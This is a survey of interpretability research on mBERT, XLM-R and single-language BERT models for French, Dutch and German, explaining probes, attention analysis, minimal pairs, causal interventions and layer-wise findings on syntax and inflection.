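# Multilingual and language-specific BERT models as objects of interpretability research

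## The models and the methods for looking inside them

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers), which Google released in 2018, is a neural network that computes a vector for each word in a sentence. The vector is a list of numbers, 768 in the common model size, and depends on the surrounding words. Other programs use these vectors to tag parts of speech, identify names or classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable. The first BERT handled only English. Multilingual BERT (mBERT), trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages, followed within weeks. Over the next two years, universities, companies and at least one state library trained versions for French, Dutch, German and other individual languages.

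BERT models learn from raw text, and they store whatever they learn about nouns or subjects somewhere among a hundred million or more unlabelled numbers. Interpretability research tries to find it. BERT models suit this work because the architecture stays nearly constant while the language changes. Researchers can therefore test whether the same structure appears in the same layer for French and for Dutch, and whether a model trained on 104 languages stores one shared grammar or a separate one for each language. Most of the studies date from 2019 to 2023, and the models are small by the standards of 2026, but new ones still appear. *GeistBERT* (2025) introduced a German model no larger than its forerunners.

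### From text to vectors

One short sentence will serve as the example from here on: *The dogs near the house bark.*

BERT's input is a sequence of subword tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Common words have their own entries, and a word without one is split into pieces, such as *dog* plus *s* for *dogs*. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used WordPiece with a vocabulary of 30,000 entries. Later models often use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces, or SentencePiece, which works on raw text without first splitting it into words.

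Each token enters the network as the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for its position and one for its text segment. At this stage, *bark* has the same token vector whether the sentence concerns dogs or trees. The network then revises all the vectors in a series of layers. BERT-base, the size that nearly all the studies use, has 12 layers.

The part of a layer that moves information between words is the attention head. A head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value for each token. If the rows of Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of the whole sentence, the head's output is

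softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The product QKᵀ contains one score for every pair of tokens. The entry in the row for *bark* and the column for *dogs* is the dot product of the query of *bark* with the key of *dogs*. The head divides each score by √d, where d is the length of a key. In BERT-base, d is 64, so the divisor is 8. Without this division, long vectors would produce large scores and push nearly all the weight onto one token. Softmax then exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their sum, which produces positive weights that add up to 1. If, for example, the scaled scores for *bark* were 3 for *dogs*, 1 for *house*, 1 for *bark* itself and 0 for each of the other three words, the weights would be about 70% for *dogs*, 10% each for *house* and *bark*, and 3.5% for each of the rest. The head would average the value vectors using these weights, so the resulting vector for *bark*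 would come mostly from the value vector of *dogs*.

Each of BERT-base's 12 layers has 12 attention heads running in parallel, for 144 in total. The layer combines the heads' outputs, adds them to its input vectors, and passes the result at each position through a small neural network. After the first layer, the vector at the position of *dogs* therefore also contains information from other positions in the text.

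The training task is masked language modelling. The training program hides some tokens, and for each gap the network assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary. In *The dogs near the house ___*, a good network would put much of its probability on *bark*, *sleep* or *wait*. In *The ___ near the house bark*, the verb has no *s*, which shows that the missing noun is plural. BERT can use this clue because its attention runs in both directions, whereas a GPT-type model can use only the words to the left of the gap. Training makes small changes to all the weights to lower the penalty −log p(correct token).

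Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens for prediction. They replaced 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not mask all of them because the marker never occurs in the texts on which people later use the model. They added a second task, next-sentence prediction, in which the model decides whether the second of two stretches of text followed the first or came from elsewhere in the corpus. This task turned out to be weak. *BERTje* (de Vries, van Cranenburgh and colleagues, 2019) explains that a random stretch of text usually has a different topic, so a network can solve the task by comparing topics. RoBERTa, a 2019 revision of the training recipe, dropped it. RoBERTa also draws new masks on every pass through the data and trains for longer, on more text, in larger batches. Several of the single-language models add whole-word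 masking, which hides all the pieces of a word together, so that the network cannot use a visible *dog* to predict *s*.

### One model for 104 languages, and models for one

mBERT has the same 12 layers as English BERT. What differs is the text and the vocabulary. Google took the Wikipedias of 104 languages, chosen essentially for their size, and built one WordPiece vocabulary for all of them. Since English would have swamped the small languages, the developers raised each language's share of the text to the power 0.7 and rescaled the results before sampling. A language with a thousand times the text of another then comes up only about 126 times as often (1000 to the power 0.7). The same weighting shaped the vocabulary.

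mBERT's training data contains no translations and, as Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) point out in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, no labels for the language of a text. No part of the training objective pushes a word and its translation toward similar vectors. The letters *die* spell an English verb, a German article and a Dutch pronoun, and if they form one token, mBERT gives all three the same initial vector and can use only the neighbouring words to tell them apart. Anything the languages share inside mBERT is therefore a by-product of learning to guess words.

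XLM-R is a multilingual model from 2019 that some of the later studies use alongside mBERT. It follows the RoBERTa recipe and was trained on 2.5 terabytes of filtered web text in 100 languages. Its vocabulary has 250,002 entries according to *GottBERT* (2020), about twice as many as mBERT's.

The French models came out at almost the same time. Martin, Muller and colleagues (2019) trained CamemBERT on the French part of OSCAR, a collection of pages from the Common Crawl web archive that are sorted by language, with little other filtering. Le, Vial and colleagues (2019) trained FlauBERT on 24 French corpora, including Wikipedia, books and web pages. They cleaned the text heavily, which reduced the web text from 215GB to 43GB.

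The Dutch model BERTje was trained on novels, news, a reference corpus and Wikipedia. Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020) trained RobBERT on the Dutch part of OSCAR, in one version with RoBERTa's default tokenizer and another with a Dutch tokenizer. The name came from the training task of filling in missing words, when the model completed the Dutch for "My name is ___BERT" with *Rob*.

German has the longest series of BERT models. The company deepset released *German BERT* in June 2019, and dbmdz (2019), the digital library team of the Bavarian State Library, released another model that autumn. People from both groups then worked together, and *German's Next Language Model* (Chan, Schweter and Möller, 2020) presented GBERT, which was trained on ten times as much text and with whole-word masking.

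| Model | Year | Training text | Recipe | Tokenizer | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 2018 | 104 Wikipedias | BERT | WordPiece | about 110,000 announced; 119,547 in the cased release |
| deepset German BERT | 2019 | Wikipedia, news, court decisions; 12GB | BERT | WordPiece | about 30,000 |
| DBMDZ German BERT | 2019 | Wikipedia, subtitles, EU publications, web and news text; 16GB | BERT | WordPiece | about 31,000 |
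| CamemBERT | 2019 | French OSCAR; 138GB | RoBERTa, whole-word masking | SentencePiece | 32,000 |
| FlauBERT | 2019 | 24 French corpora; 71GB | RoBERTa | BPE | 50,000 in the paper; about 68,000 in the release |
| BERTje | 2019 | Novels, news, reference corpus, Wikipedia; 12GB | BERT, whole-word masking, sentence-order task | WordPiece | 30,000 |
| RobBERT | 2020 | Dutch OSCAR; 39GB | RoBERTa | byte-level BPE | 50,000 (v1); 40,000 (v2) |
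| GBERT | 2020 | German OSCAR, OPUS, Wikipedia, court decisions; 163GB | BERT, whole-word masking | WordPiece | about 31,000 |

All the rows describe base-size models with 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers, so "layer 7" refers to the same depth in each. Their total sizes still differ. Chan and colleagues count 172 million parameters in mBERT and 110 million in the base-size GBERT. Since the layers are equally large, almost all of the extra 62 million must be in mBERT's token vectors, one for each vocabulary entry.

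Comparing CamemBERT with mBERT does not isolate the effect of training on one language rather than many, because the models also differ in the kind of text (web pages for CamemBERT, Wikipedia for mBERT), the amount of French, the training procedure, whether masking covers whole words, and the number of vocabulary entries dedicated to French. The gap in data can be large. mBERT's only Dutch text was Wikipedia, which came to 1.5GB when de Vries and colleagues downloaded it, an eighth of the data used to train BERTje. For German, Chan and colleagues put Wikipedia at 6GB of their 163GB.

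Single-language models also differ from one another in how much training they received. FlauBERT trained for 224,000 steps of 8,192 sequences, or about 1.8 billion sequences. RobBERT trained for roughly 16,000 steps at the same batch size, a fourteenth as many. No two models in the table differ only in the number of languages. The closest to controlled comparisons are between models of the same language, such as the two RobBERTs, which use different tokenizers. These comparisons can show the effects of data and tokenizer, but not of multilinguality. So when a study finds a structure in CamemBERT but not in mBERT, the number of languages is one of five or six possible explanations.

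### Dependency trees and how to score them

Many studies test whether a model's vectors or attention weights reflect syntax by comparing them with a description of the sentence's structure, usually a dependency tree. In a dependency tree, every word except one is linked to its head, the word it depends on grammatically. The remaining word is the root, generally the main verb.

Universal Dependencies (UD) is a scheme for drawing such trees with the same relation names and 17 part-of-speech tags in every language. Annotators have applied it to collections of sentences, called treebanks, in many languages, either by hand or by correcting automatic annotations. Pires and colleagues used part-of-speech data for 41 of these languages. The example looks like this under UD.

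| Word | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| The | dogs | determiner |
| dogs | bark | subject |
| near | house | case marker |
| the | house | determiner |
| house | dogs | modifier of a noun |
| bark | (root) | |

UUAS, the undirected unlabelled attachment score, is the percentage of these links that a method recovers, regardless of which word is the head and what the relation is called. The example has five links, so a method that ties *house* to *bark* instead of *dogs* and gets the rest right scores 4 out of 5, or 80%. The related score UAS takes direction into account, so the method must also identify *bark* as the head of *dogs*.

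These scores mean little without a baseline. Linking every word to its right-hand neighbour takes no knowledge of grammar, yet it recovers *The–dogs* and *the–house* in the example, a score of 40%. Some relations can be predicted almost entirely from position. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that for English particles, like *up* in *give up*, the rule "the head is the word to the left" is right 91.4% of the time in its newspaper text.

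Scores also depend on the annotation scheme. UD makes content words the heads, so *near* attaches to *house*. The older Stanford scheme, which Clark and colleagues used, attaches *near* to *dogs* and *house* to *near*. A method that reproduced the Stanford tree perfectly would score only 80% on the UD version of the example, and the neighbour rule, which scores 40% on the UD version, would score 60% on the Stanford version. A low score may therefore mean that a model has organised the sentence in some other reasonable way, and scores from studies that use different schemes are not directly comparable.

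### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on another model's vectors. To test for grammatical number, a researcher runs thousands of sentences through mBERT, saves the vector of each noun at, say, layer 5, and trains the probe to predict "singular" or "plural" from the vector alone. mBERT's weights stay frozen, whereas fine-tuning alters the whole network. The simplest probe multiplies the vector h by a matrix W and takes softmax(Wh + b). If it labels nouns correctly in sentences held back from its training, layer 5 contains information about number that a linear map can extract. Repeating this for every layer gives a curve that shows where the property is easiest to extract. Another design, the structural probe, fits a linear map under which distances between word vectors approximate distances in the syntax tree.

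A good score doesn't show that the rest of the network uses the information. A vector of 768 numbers encodes many correlated properties, and one can be present only because it correlates with something the network does need. A poor score doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too simple or its training set too small. Small training sets are a serious concern in multilingual work because treebanks vary so much in size. Of the French UD treebanks that Martin and colleagues used, one has 389,363 tokens and another 27,658.

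The more basic difficulty is that a probe can memorise answers from its training data. *Dogs* is plural in every sentence, so a probe trained on *dogs* can learn to label it plural from any vector that identifies the word. Researchers use baselines to measure how much of the score comes from this memorisation.

One baseline is an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, on which the researcher trains the same probe. Its vectors still differ from word to word and from position to position, and a probe can learn a surprising amount from those differences. Clark and colleagues used a stricter variant that kept BERT's trained token and position vectors and randomised only the layers above, so any advantage of the real model had to come from what those layers compute. Another baseline uses only word position, through either a fixed rule like the neighbour rule or a probe that receives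 only the distances between words.

John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) to measure how well a probe can memorise. They assign every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that *dogs* might always be class 7 and *house* always class 2, and train the same probe to predict these labels. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A large probe can do well on both, and then its success on the real task is weak evidence that the model encodes the property being tested. This is a reason to prefer simple probes, though it does not determine how simple they should be. A linear probe will miss a property that the network stores non-linearly.

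Comparing models is also difficult because a tokenizer may split a word into several pieces, each with its own vector. When this happens, Pires and colleagues use the prediction for the first piece. Martin and colleagues do the same when they fine-tune, but average the pieces when they use CamemBERT's vectors as fixed inputs. Goliakova and Langlois (2024), in *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?*, avoid the problem by keeping only words that are a single token in the model being tested. This leaves 3,858 French nouns for the cased mBERT, 8,945 for CamemBERT and 12,807 for the cased FlauBERT, so each model is tested on a different list, and mBERT's presumably leans toward the most common words. None of these choices is wrong, but each can shift a result enough to matter when two models are close.

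### Reading attention weights

Attention weights look easier to interpret than vectors, because each one measures how much one token contributes to the next version of another. Clark and colleagues used every head as a predictor without any training. For each word, they took the other word with the largest weight as the head's prediction and checked it against the dependency tree. If a head regularly predicts *bark* for *dogs*, it behaves like a subject detector. When a word was split into several tokens, they added up the weights going *to* its pieces and averaged the weights coming *from* them, which keeps each word's total at 1. With no training on labels, the method can't memorise them, but searching 144 heads for the best match to each of several dozen relations will turn up some good matches by chance. The head should therefore be chosen on one set of sentences and scored on another,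 and the positional baselines apply as before.

Whether attention weights *explain* a prediction is a separate question, which two papers publicly disputed in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied older, recurrent networks with one layer of attention on top, on text classification, question answering and inference tasks. They reasoned that if the weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. The agreement was generally weak. They also searched, one example at a time, for very different weights that left the output almost unchanged, and often found them. If a model classifies a review as negative whether the weight falls on *awful* or on *the*, a picture of the original weights hardly explains the classification.

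In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter objected mainly that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that produced them. A trained network computes its attention with the same parameters as everything else, so weights chosen afterwards for a single example do not amount to a rival network. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete rival models to match the original's outputs while attending elsewhere. This was harder than choosing weights for single examples, though how much harder varied by dataset. On some of the datasets, uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, which means that attention contributed little there and that those datasets could not be used to settle whether attention explains a model's predictions. They also used the weights to guide a simpler model, and the learned weights helped it more than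 the adversarial ones did.

The two papers disagree mainly about what an explanation must provide. Jain and Wallace wanted something close to the single reason for an output, with no equally good alternative, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought it enough for attention weights to give a plausible account and carry real information about the task. Both papers warn that a heat map of those weights establishes very little on its own.

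BERT's attention formula is another reason to interpret its weights with care. Each weight multiplies a value vector, so a large weight has little effect if that vector is short. Above the first layer, the weight on the position of *dogs* also applies to everything that earlier layers have mixed into that position. And the vector that enters a layer is added to the heads' output, so information can reach higher layers without showing in any attention map. A match between a head and a grammatical relation is therefore good evidence that the head's weights follow the relation, but it doesn't show that the model needs the head to get its verbs right.

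### Prediction tests on minimal pairs

A third approach tests the model's predictions instead of examining its internals. It uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and of which only one is grammatical, such as *The dogs near the house bark* and *The dogs near the house barks*. The researcher masks the verb, and the model passes if it gives *bark* a higher probability than *barks*. The phrase *near the house* puts a singular noun closest to the verb, so a model that merely agrees with the nearest noun will fail. The test uses the task BERT was trained on, so it requires no additional classifier, and a pass shows that number information reaches the output, which a probe cannot show.

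Delobelle and colleagues tested whether a model could choose between the Dutch words *die* and *dat* in text from the European Parliament. Both can mean "that" or "which", and the choice depends roughly on whether the noun they refer to is a neuter singular. The researchers masked 288,799 occurrences and checked which of the two words the model rated higher. mBERT was right 90.21% of the time without any extra training, compared with 66.70% for always answering with the more common word. A weakness of the method is that an unknown share of the right answers has nothing to do with gender, because *dat* also introduces clauses, as in "I think that...".

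Researchers can reduce this problem by writing sentences to a template, but the results are sentences that nobody would naturally produce. Word frequency can still decide the result when the two candidates have similar probabilities. The comparison is also clean only if both candidates are single tokens, which is less common in multilingual models because a vocabulary shared by 104 languages contains fewer complete verb forms for each of them. Prediction tests can't show how a model reaches its answer. Two models with identical scores may compute agreement in different layers, or one may use a general rule for number while the other has memorized common noun–verb combinations.

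### Causal interventions

To learn what information the network uses, one has to change something inside it and see how the output changes. Suppose a researcher runs *The dog near the house ___* through the model and saves the vector at the position of *dog* in layer 6. She then runs *The dogs near the house ___*, replaces the layer 6 vector at *dogs* with the saved one, and lets the remaining layers run. The effect is the change in log p(*barks*)/p(*bark*) between the ordinary run of the plural sentence and the altered one. If the ratio shifts toward the singular verb, that position in that layer carries number information on which the prediction depends. One can also intervene on smaller parts by switching off a single head, setting one of the 768 numbers to another value, or erasing the direction in the vectors from which a probe reads number. Erasing that direction tests whether the model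 uses the information the probe found.

Interventions support stronger conclusions than the other methods, but they can also mislead. A saved vector differs from the one it replaces in more than grammatical number, so the swap may change several things at once. An altered network can end up in a state that no real sentence would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about normal operation. A null result is ambiguous because other heads may carry the same information and compensate. Nearly any large enough disturbance does some damage, so an intervention, like a probe, needs a baseline. The usual one is a random change of equal size. If erasing an arbitrary direction shifts the verb prediction as much as erasing the number direction, the experiment gives no evidence of an effect specific to number.

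## Word classes and inflection, layer by layer

In *The dogs near the house bark*, *bark* could be a noun or a verb, and only the rest of the sentence shows which. Traditional natural language processing (NLP) software analyzed sentences in a fixed order. One program tagged each word with a part of speech, a parser built a tree from the tagged words, and further programs worked out who did what to whom and which expressions referred to the same person. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, claimed that English BERT had learned much the same order on its own, with word classes readable in the lower layers and reference in the higher ones. Much of the layer-by-layer research on other languages compares its results with this claim.

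### The classical order in English BERT

Tenney and colleagues kept BERT's weights frozen and trained probes for eight tasks. The tasks included parts of speech, phrases, dependency links, named entities (is *Toronto* a place or an organisation?), semantic roles (who acted, and on what?) and coreference (do *Maria* and *she* refer to the same person?). Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through BERT.

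These probes read all the layers at once. For word i, the input was a weighted mix,

hᵢ = γ Σₗ sₗ hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

where hᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ is the word's vector after layer l, and layer 0 is the input embedding, before any context has come in. The weights sₗ are positive and add up to 1, and γ is a single scaling factor. Training adjusts the weights together with the probe, so a large weight means that the layer was useful for the task. As a summary, Tenney and colleagues took the centre of gravity of the weights, Σₗ l·sₗ. A probe with 20% of its weight on layer 4, 50% on layer 5 and 30% on layer 6 has its centre of gravity at 5.1.

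The weights show which layers help, but not how many layers the probe needs to answer correctly. Tenney and colleagues therefore also trained a series of probes, the first using layer 0 alone, the next mixing layers 0 and 1, and so on up to the top layer. If the score rises when layer 6 is added, the probe can get information from layer 6 that it could not get from the layers below.

On the 24-layer BERT-large, both measures put parts of speech lowest, followed by phrases, dependency links, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer BERT-base gave roughly the same order. The measures disagreed about absolute depth. The largest gains in score came in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shallow cues being enough for most examples, with only the hard ones needing the higher layers. At layer 0, 89% of part-of-speech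 tags were already correct. Named entities have no clear place in the order, because the probes labelled many of them correctly at layer 1 but their mixing weights were slightly higher in the high layers.

So the claim is about averages, and about the depth at which a probe can read a property. Individual sentences often did not follow the order. In a sports report in which a player "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. After the probes identified Toronto as the target of "smoked", the entity label changed to an organisation, the team. A strict pipeline could not do this, because its later stages never correct earlier ones.

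### BERTje and mBERT on Dutch

De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020) ran a similar experiment on Dutch with BERTje and mBERT in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*. They trained two probes for every combination of model, task and layer. One used only that layer's vectors, and the other used a learned weighted mix of that layer and all the layers below it. When the single-layer score drops from one layer to the next, some information has become harder for the probe to extract. When the mixed score rises, the new layer has added information that the lower layers lacked. Both changes sometimes occurred at the same layer, which suggests that the models lose some information to make room for other information.

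The experiment covered four tasks on six datasets. Part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling each used two UD treebanks, LassySmall (Wikipedia articles) and Alpino (news). The named entity data came from newspaper text, and the coreference data from a separate Dutch corpus, SoNaR-1. Dependency labelling was easier than parsing because the probe received a head and its dependent phrase and only had to predict the relation between them. For coreference, the probe predicted whether two expressions matched, and half of the pairs did.

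Both models followed roughly the English order. The mixing weights peaked in layers 5 to 9 and fell towards the top. For tagging and dependencies, the curves looked much the same on Wikipedia as on news. But in every task mBERT's weights peaked in a lower layer than BERTje's. The BERTje probes also put more weight on layer 0 than the mBERT probes did, except in coreference, where the two models hardly differed.

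The difference at layer 0 probably arises because mBERT's input vector for a piece like *die* is shared by several languages, while BERTje's input vectors only represent Dutch. A better input vector helps little with coreference because coreference depends so much on context.

mBERT's earlier peak is harder to explain. De Vries and colleagues suggest that a masked language model first generalises away from the words, then turns the generalisations back into words because it has to predict particular tokens. They conjecture that mBERT may have to start the second step sooner because it has a larger vocabulary and handles many languages. No experiment in the study varied the vocabulary or the number of languages, and BERTje was also trained on about eight times as much Dutch text, with whole-word masking and a different second training task. Retraining BERTje with a vocabulary of mBERT's size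 would be a more direct test.

The peaks themselves also need careful interpretation. Each layer adds its output to its input, so neighbouring layers have a lot in common, and a probe can shift weight between them with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy on named entities ranged only from 97.9% to 99.1% across all the probes, so the weights for that task reflect differences of about one answer in a hundred. Coreference accuracy varied more, from 63.0% to 72.9%. The shift went the same way in all six datasets, which suggests a real difference, although the tagging and dependency datasets use the same sentences and so are not fully independent.

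### Which word classes stay readable

A score for a whole task averages over words that any layer can handle and words that are difficult. To study the difficult ones, de Vries and colleagues compared the answers of single-layer part-of-speech probes on LassySmall word by word, with 13 probes for each model. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words, so the analysis used the remaining 1,720, which at least one probe got wrong.

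Closed-class words (determiners, pronouns, auxiliaries and other small sets that rarely gain members) became easier to identify over the first six layers and then stayed that way, except for subordinating conjunctions, which became somewhat harder to identify. The results for BERTje and mBERT were almost identical.

In the later layers, the probes scored lower on average for open-class words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs), with the clearest decline for adjectives and adverbs. Scores for nouns and proper nouns peaked early and then fell slightly in BERTje, but stayed fairly stable in mBERT. Verbs were the exception, as their scores kept improving for longer. In the lower half of both models, the probes more often mistook proper nouns for pronouns or auxiliary verbs, errors that context can correct. In the upper half, they more often mistook nouns and proper nouns for adjectives.

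The BERTje probes tagged the adjective *Duitstalig* ("German-speaking") correctly at the bottom and top of the network, but tagged it as a proper noun in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Its meaning is close to that of a name. The Dutch word *maar* can mean "but" or "only", and in a sentence where it meant "but", the probes tagged it as an adverb in layers 3 to 7 of mBERT and in layers 4, 5 and 10 of BERTje. Errors like these led de Vries and colleagues to conclude that meaning matters more than word class for the final prediction, and that anyone using the vectors as fixed inputs should combine several layers instead of picking the best one.

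The analysis magnifies the fading by keeping only the words on which some probe had failed; the differences between layers would be small in ordinary text. The study also has no control tasks, so memorisation remains a possible cause. If word identity becomes harder to read in higher layers, a probe that has memorised words' tags will lose some open-class tags for that reason alone, whereas the closed classes contain so few words that memorising them remains easy. The verbs do not fit this account very well, so memorisation is probably not the full explanation.

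### Inflection in five single-language models

Part-of-speech tags leave out most of what an inflected language marks on its words. German *der* is a determiner wherever it means "the", but it is nominative in *der Hund bellt* ("the dog barks"), dative in *mit der Frau* ("with the woman") and genitive in *das Haus der Frau* ("the woman's house"). In *A Systematic Analysis of Morphological Content in BERT Models for Multiple Languages*, Edmiston (2020) tested whether BERT models distinguish such uses, with one single-language model for each of five languages: the French CamemBERT, the DBMDZ German BERT, the English BERT, the Russian RuBERT and the Spanish BETO.

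The tests covered up to seven features per language: case, gender, mood, number, person, tense and verb form (finite, infinitive and so on). For each value of a feature, such as "dative", Edmiston drew 750 words in their sentences from UD resources, with fewer for mood in French and Spanish because imperatives were rare. Edmiston then tested how well three methods sorted the vectors by value. K-means clustering groups nearby vectors without using labels. The linear classifier and a small neural network were trained on 85% of the examples and tested on the rest. The scores are F1 values, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of predicted datives that are correct with the share of true datives that the method finds.

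| Model | Linear classifier | Same, untrained network | Linear, input layer | Linear, best layer | K-means | K-means, untrained network | Ambiguous forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamemBERT (French) | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 10.3% |
| DBMDZ (German) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 26.0% |
| BERT (English) | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 18.1% |
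| RuBERT (Russian) | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 14.1% |
| BETO (Spanish) | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 6.1% |

The linear scores average 0.98 for French and 0.93 for German, and the neural network did no better (0.97 and 0.92). Edmiston concluded that the models divide their vector space into convex regions, one for each value of a feature. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier can only draw convex regions, so the finding is that new examples mostly fall in the correct region.

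Clustering the vectors, by contrast, gave scores close to those for untrained networks. The vectors evidently differ in so many other respects that inflection does not determine which of them lie near each other. Finding the few directions that separate singular from plural, or past from present, requires labelled examples.

The layers add little for French. CamemBERT's input vectors, which contain no context, already score 0.95, and the best layers add four points. German scores rise from 0.85 to 0.96, peaking in layers 6 to 9, and Russian has a similar curve. Edmiston guesses that the simpler word forms of French, English and Spanish make the grammatical values easy to predict from spelling. On person in English, an untrained network scores 0.94 and the trained one 0.96, so that result is almost no evidence of what BERT has learned. The gap is much larger for case in Russian, where the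 untrained network scores 0.28 and the trained one 0.84.

Ambiguous forms account for many of the errors. Case had the lowest average score, at 0.87 for German and 0.84 for Russian. Across the seven features in each of these languages, those with a higher share of ambiguous forms tended to have lower scores (correlations of −0.84 and −0.87). Edmiston also split the case examples by the number of cases a form can express, up to four in German and five in Russian. Scores on the ambiguous forms rose markedly from the input to the middle layers, while scores on unambiguous German forms did not. This is the most convincing result in the study, because memorisation cannot produce it. The word *der* has the same token vector in all its uses, so a probe can only tell the dative from the nominative by using information the layers have added from other words.

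Memorisation remains a concern for the other scores. Edmiston ran no control tasks and describes no step to keep words in the training examples out of the test examples. The comparison with untrained networks helps, since their vectors also identify words, but training moves words with similar uses closer together, which could make a memorised answer easier to extend to new words. Edmiston also did not test mBERT, so the study cannot show whether training on one language produced these scores or whether a multilingual model would do just as well. It cannot rank the five models either, because any two of them also differ in language.

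### A score for agreement in attention weights

Edmiston also looked for number agreement in the attention heads, using 2,000 English, 2,000 German and 1,521 French sentences. In *les grands garçons sont...* ("the tall boys are..."), the article, adjective, noun and verb are all plural. If a head tracks agreement, these words should attend mostly to one another, and the other words in the sentence should not attend to them in particular.

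To measure this, Edmiston ignored each word's attention to itself, rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1, and used Pearson's χ², the sum of (observed − expected)² / expected. If the agreeing words make up a tenth of the sentence, they would receive 10% of a word's attention by chance. If they receive 90%, the score is 0.8²/0.1 + 0.8²/0.9, or about 7.1, and if they receive 20%, it is about 0.11. The average for the agreeing words is the head's Agree-score, and the average for the other words is its Out-score. A head that sends all its attention to subjects and verbs, whatever the starting word, would have a high Out-score as well as a high Agree-score.

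Most heads scored close to zero. Three heads in CamemBERT, seven in the English model and fifteen in the German one had an Agree-score above 2.706, Edmiston's threshold for significance at the 10% level. All of these heads were in layers 1 to 7. The highest scores were 4.03 for French, 6.88 for English and 8.61 for German. No Out-score exceeded 1.31.

The concentration in a few heads is clear enough, but it is less clear what these heads track. The significance thresholds come from a test for counts of independent observations, and attention weights are not counts. A more serious problem is that agreeing words tend to be neighbours. A head that always attends to the previous word attends from *grands* to *les* and from *garçons* to *grands*, so it would get a high Agree-score and a low Out-score without any sensitivity to number. Comparing each head with a rule based only on position, as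 Clark and colleagues did for English, would have helped to rule this out.

### mBERT and XLM-R in 42 languages

*Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models* (Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues, 2023) filled part of the gap that Edmiston had left. It introduced 247 tasks in 42 languages, each combining a language, a word class and a feature, such as "German, noun, case", and tested mBERT and XLM-R on all of them. Each task had 2,000 training, 200 development and 200 test sentences. No target word appeared in more than one of these sets, so a probe could not succeed by remembering the label of a whole word.

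The probe was a small neural network whose input was a learned mix of all the layers, usually taken at the word's last piece, where the ending is. On average, mBERT reached 90.4% and XLM-R 91.8%. A network that processed the sentence letter by letter and learned only from the 2,000 training examples reached 85.0%. Simpler linear probes came within a quarter of a point of the standard one. mBERT fell to 73.5% with trained input vectors but random layers, and to 67.0% with everything random, still well above the 41.0% for always giving the most common answer. The test words were new, but their endings often were not, which may explain why the probe beat that baseline even with random vectors.

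German case was again difficult, with 72.9% for nouns in mBERT and 80.7% in XLM-R. This test is too different from Edmiston's to show whether the single-language DBMDZ model, which scored 0.87, is better. Edmiston did not restrict the test to nouns, and in German the article often shows the case when the noun does not. XLM-R was ahead mainly in the Slavic, Semitic and Uralic languages, while the two multilingual models were level in most Germanic and Romance tasks. Acs and colleagues credit at least part of XLM-R's advantage to its larger vocabulary.

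The layer results from Acs and colleagues disagree with the classical order. When they probed single layers, the input layer and the lower layers scored roughly ten points below the full mix of layers, and the gap narrowed gradually until it almost disappeared in the upper layers. This would place inflection much higher than expected for a low-level property. The difference in test words may explain much of this. In the English study, shallow cues were enough to determine most part-of-speech tags immediately, whereas a probe tested on unfamiliar words has fewer such cues and depends more on what the layers add. If so, which layers seem to encode morphology depends partly on the test words.

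Acs and colleagues then asked which words in the sentence supply the information. Hiding the target word itself cut mBERT's average accuracy from 90.4% to 75.8%. Shuffling all the other words cut it to 84.6%. Hiding the two words before the target left 88.4%, and hiding the two words after it left 89.1%. To divide the credit more exactly, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. The players were nine positions, namely the target, the three words on either side of it, and everything further away to the left and to the right. The credit for position i is

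φ(i) = (1/n) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

where n is 9, the sum runs over every set S of the other positions, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The value v(S) is the accuracy when only the words in S are visible, rescaled from 0 for an empty sentence to 100 for a complete one. The formula thus averages how much position i adds to every possible combination of the others. With nine positions there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and each of the 247 tasks required all of them.

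For mBERT, the target word received 58.9% of the credit, the words before it 24.3% and the words after it 16.7%. XLM-R's results were almost the same, and preceding context mattered more than following context in 172 of the 247 tasks. Attention runs in both directions, so the architecture favours neither side. The asymmetry was absent in untrained networks and even stronger in the letter-by-letter network, which has a quite different design. Acs and colleagues therefore attribute it to the languages, in which words tend to take on features from what has come before.

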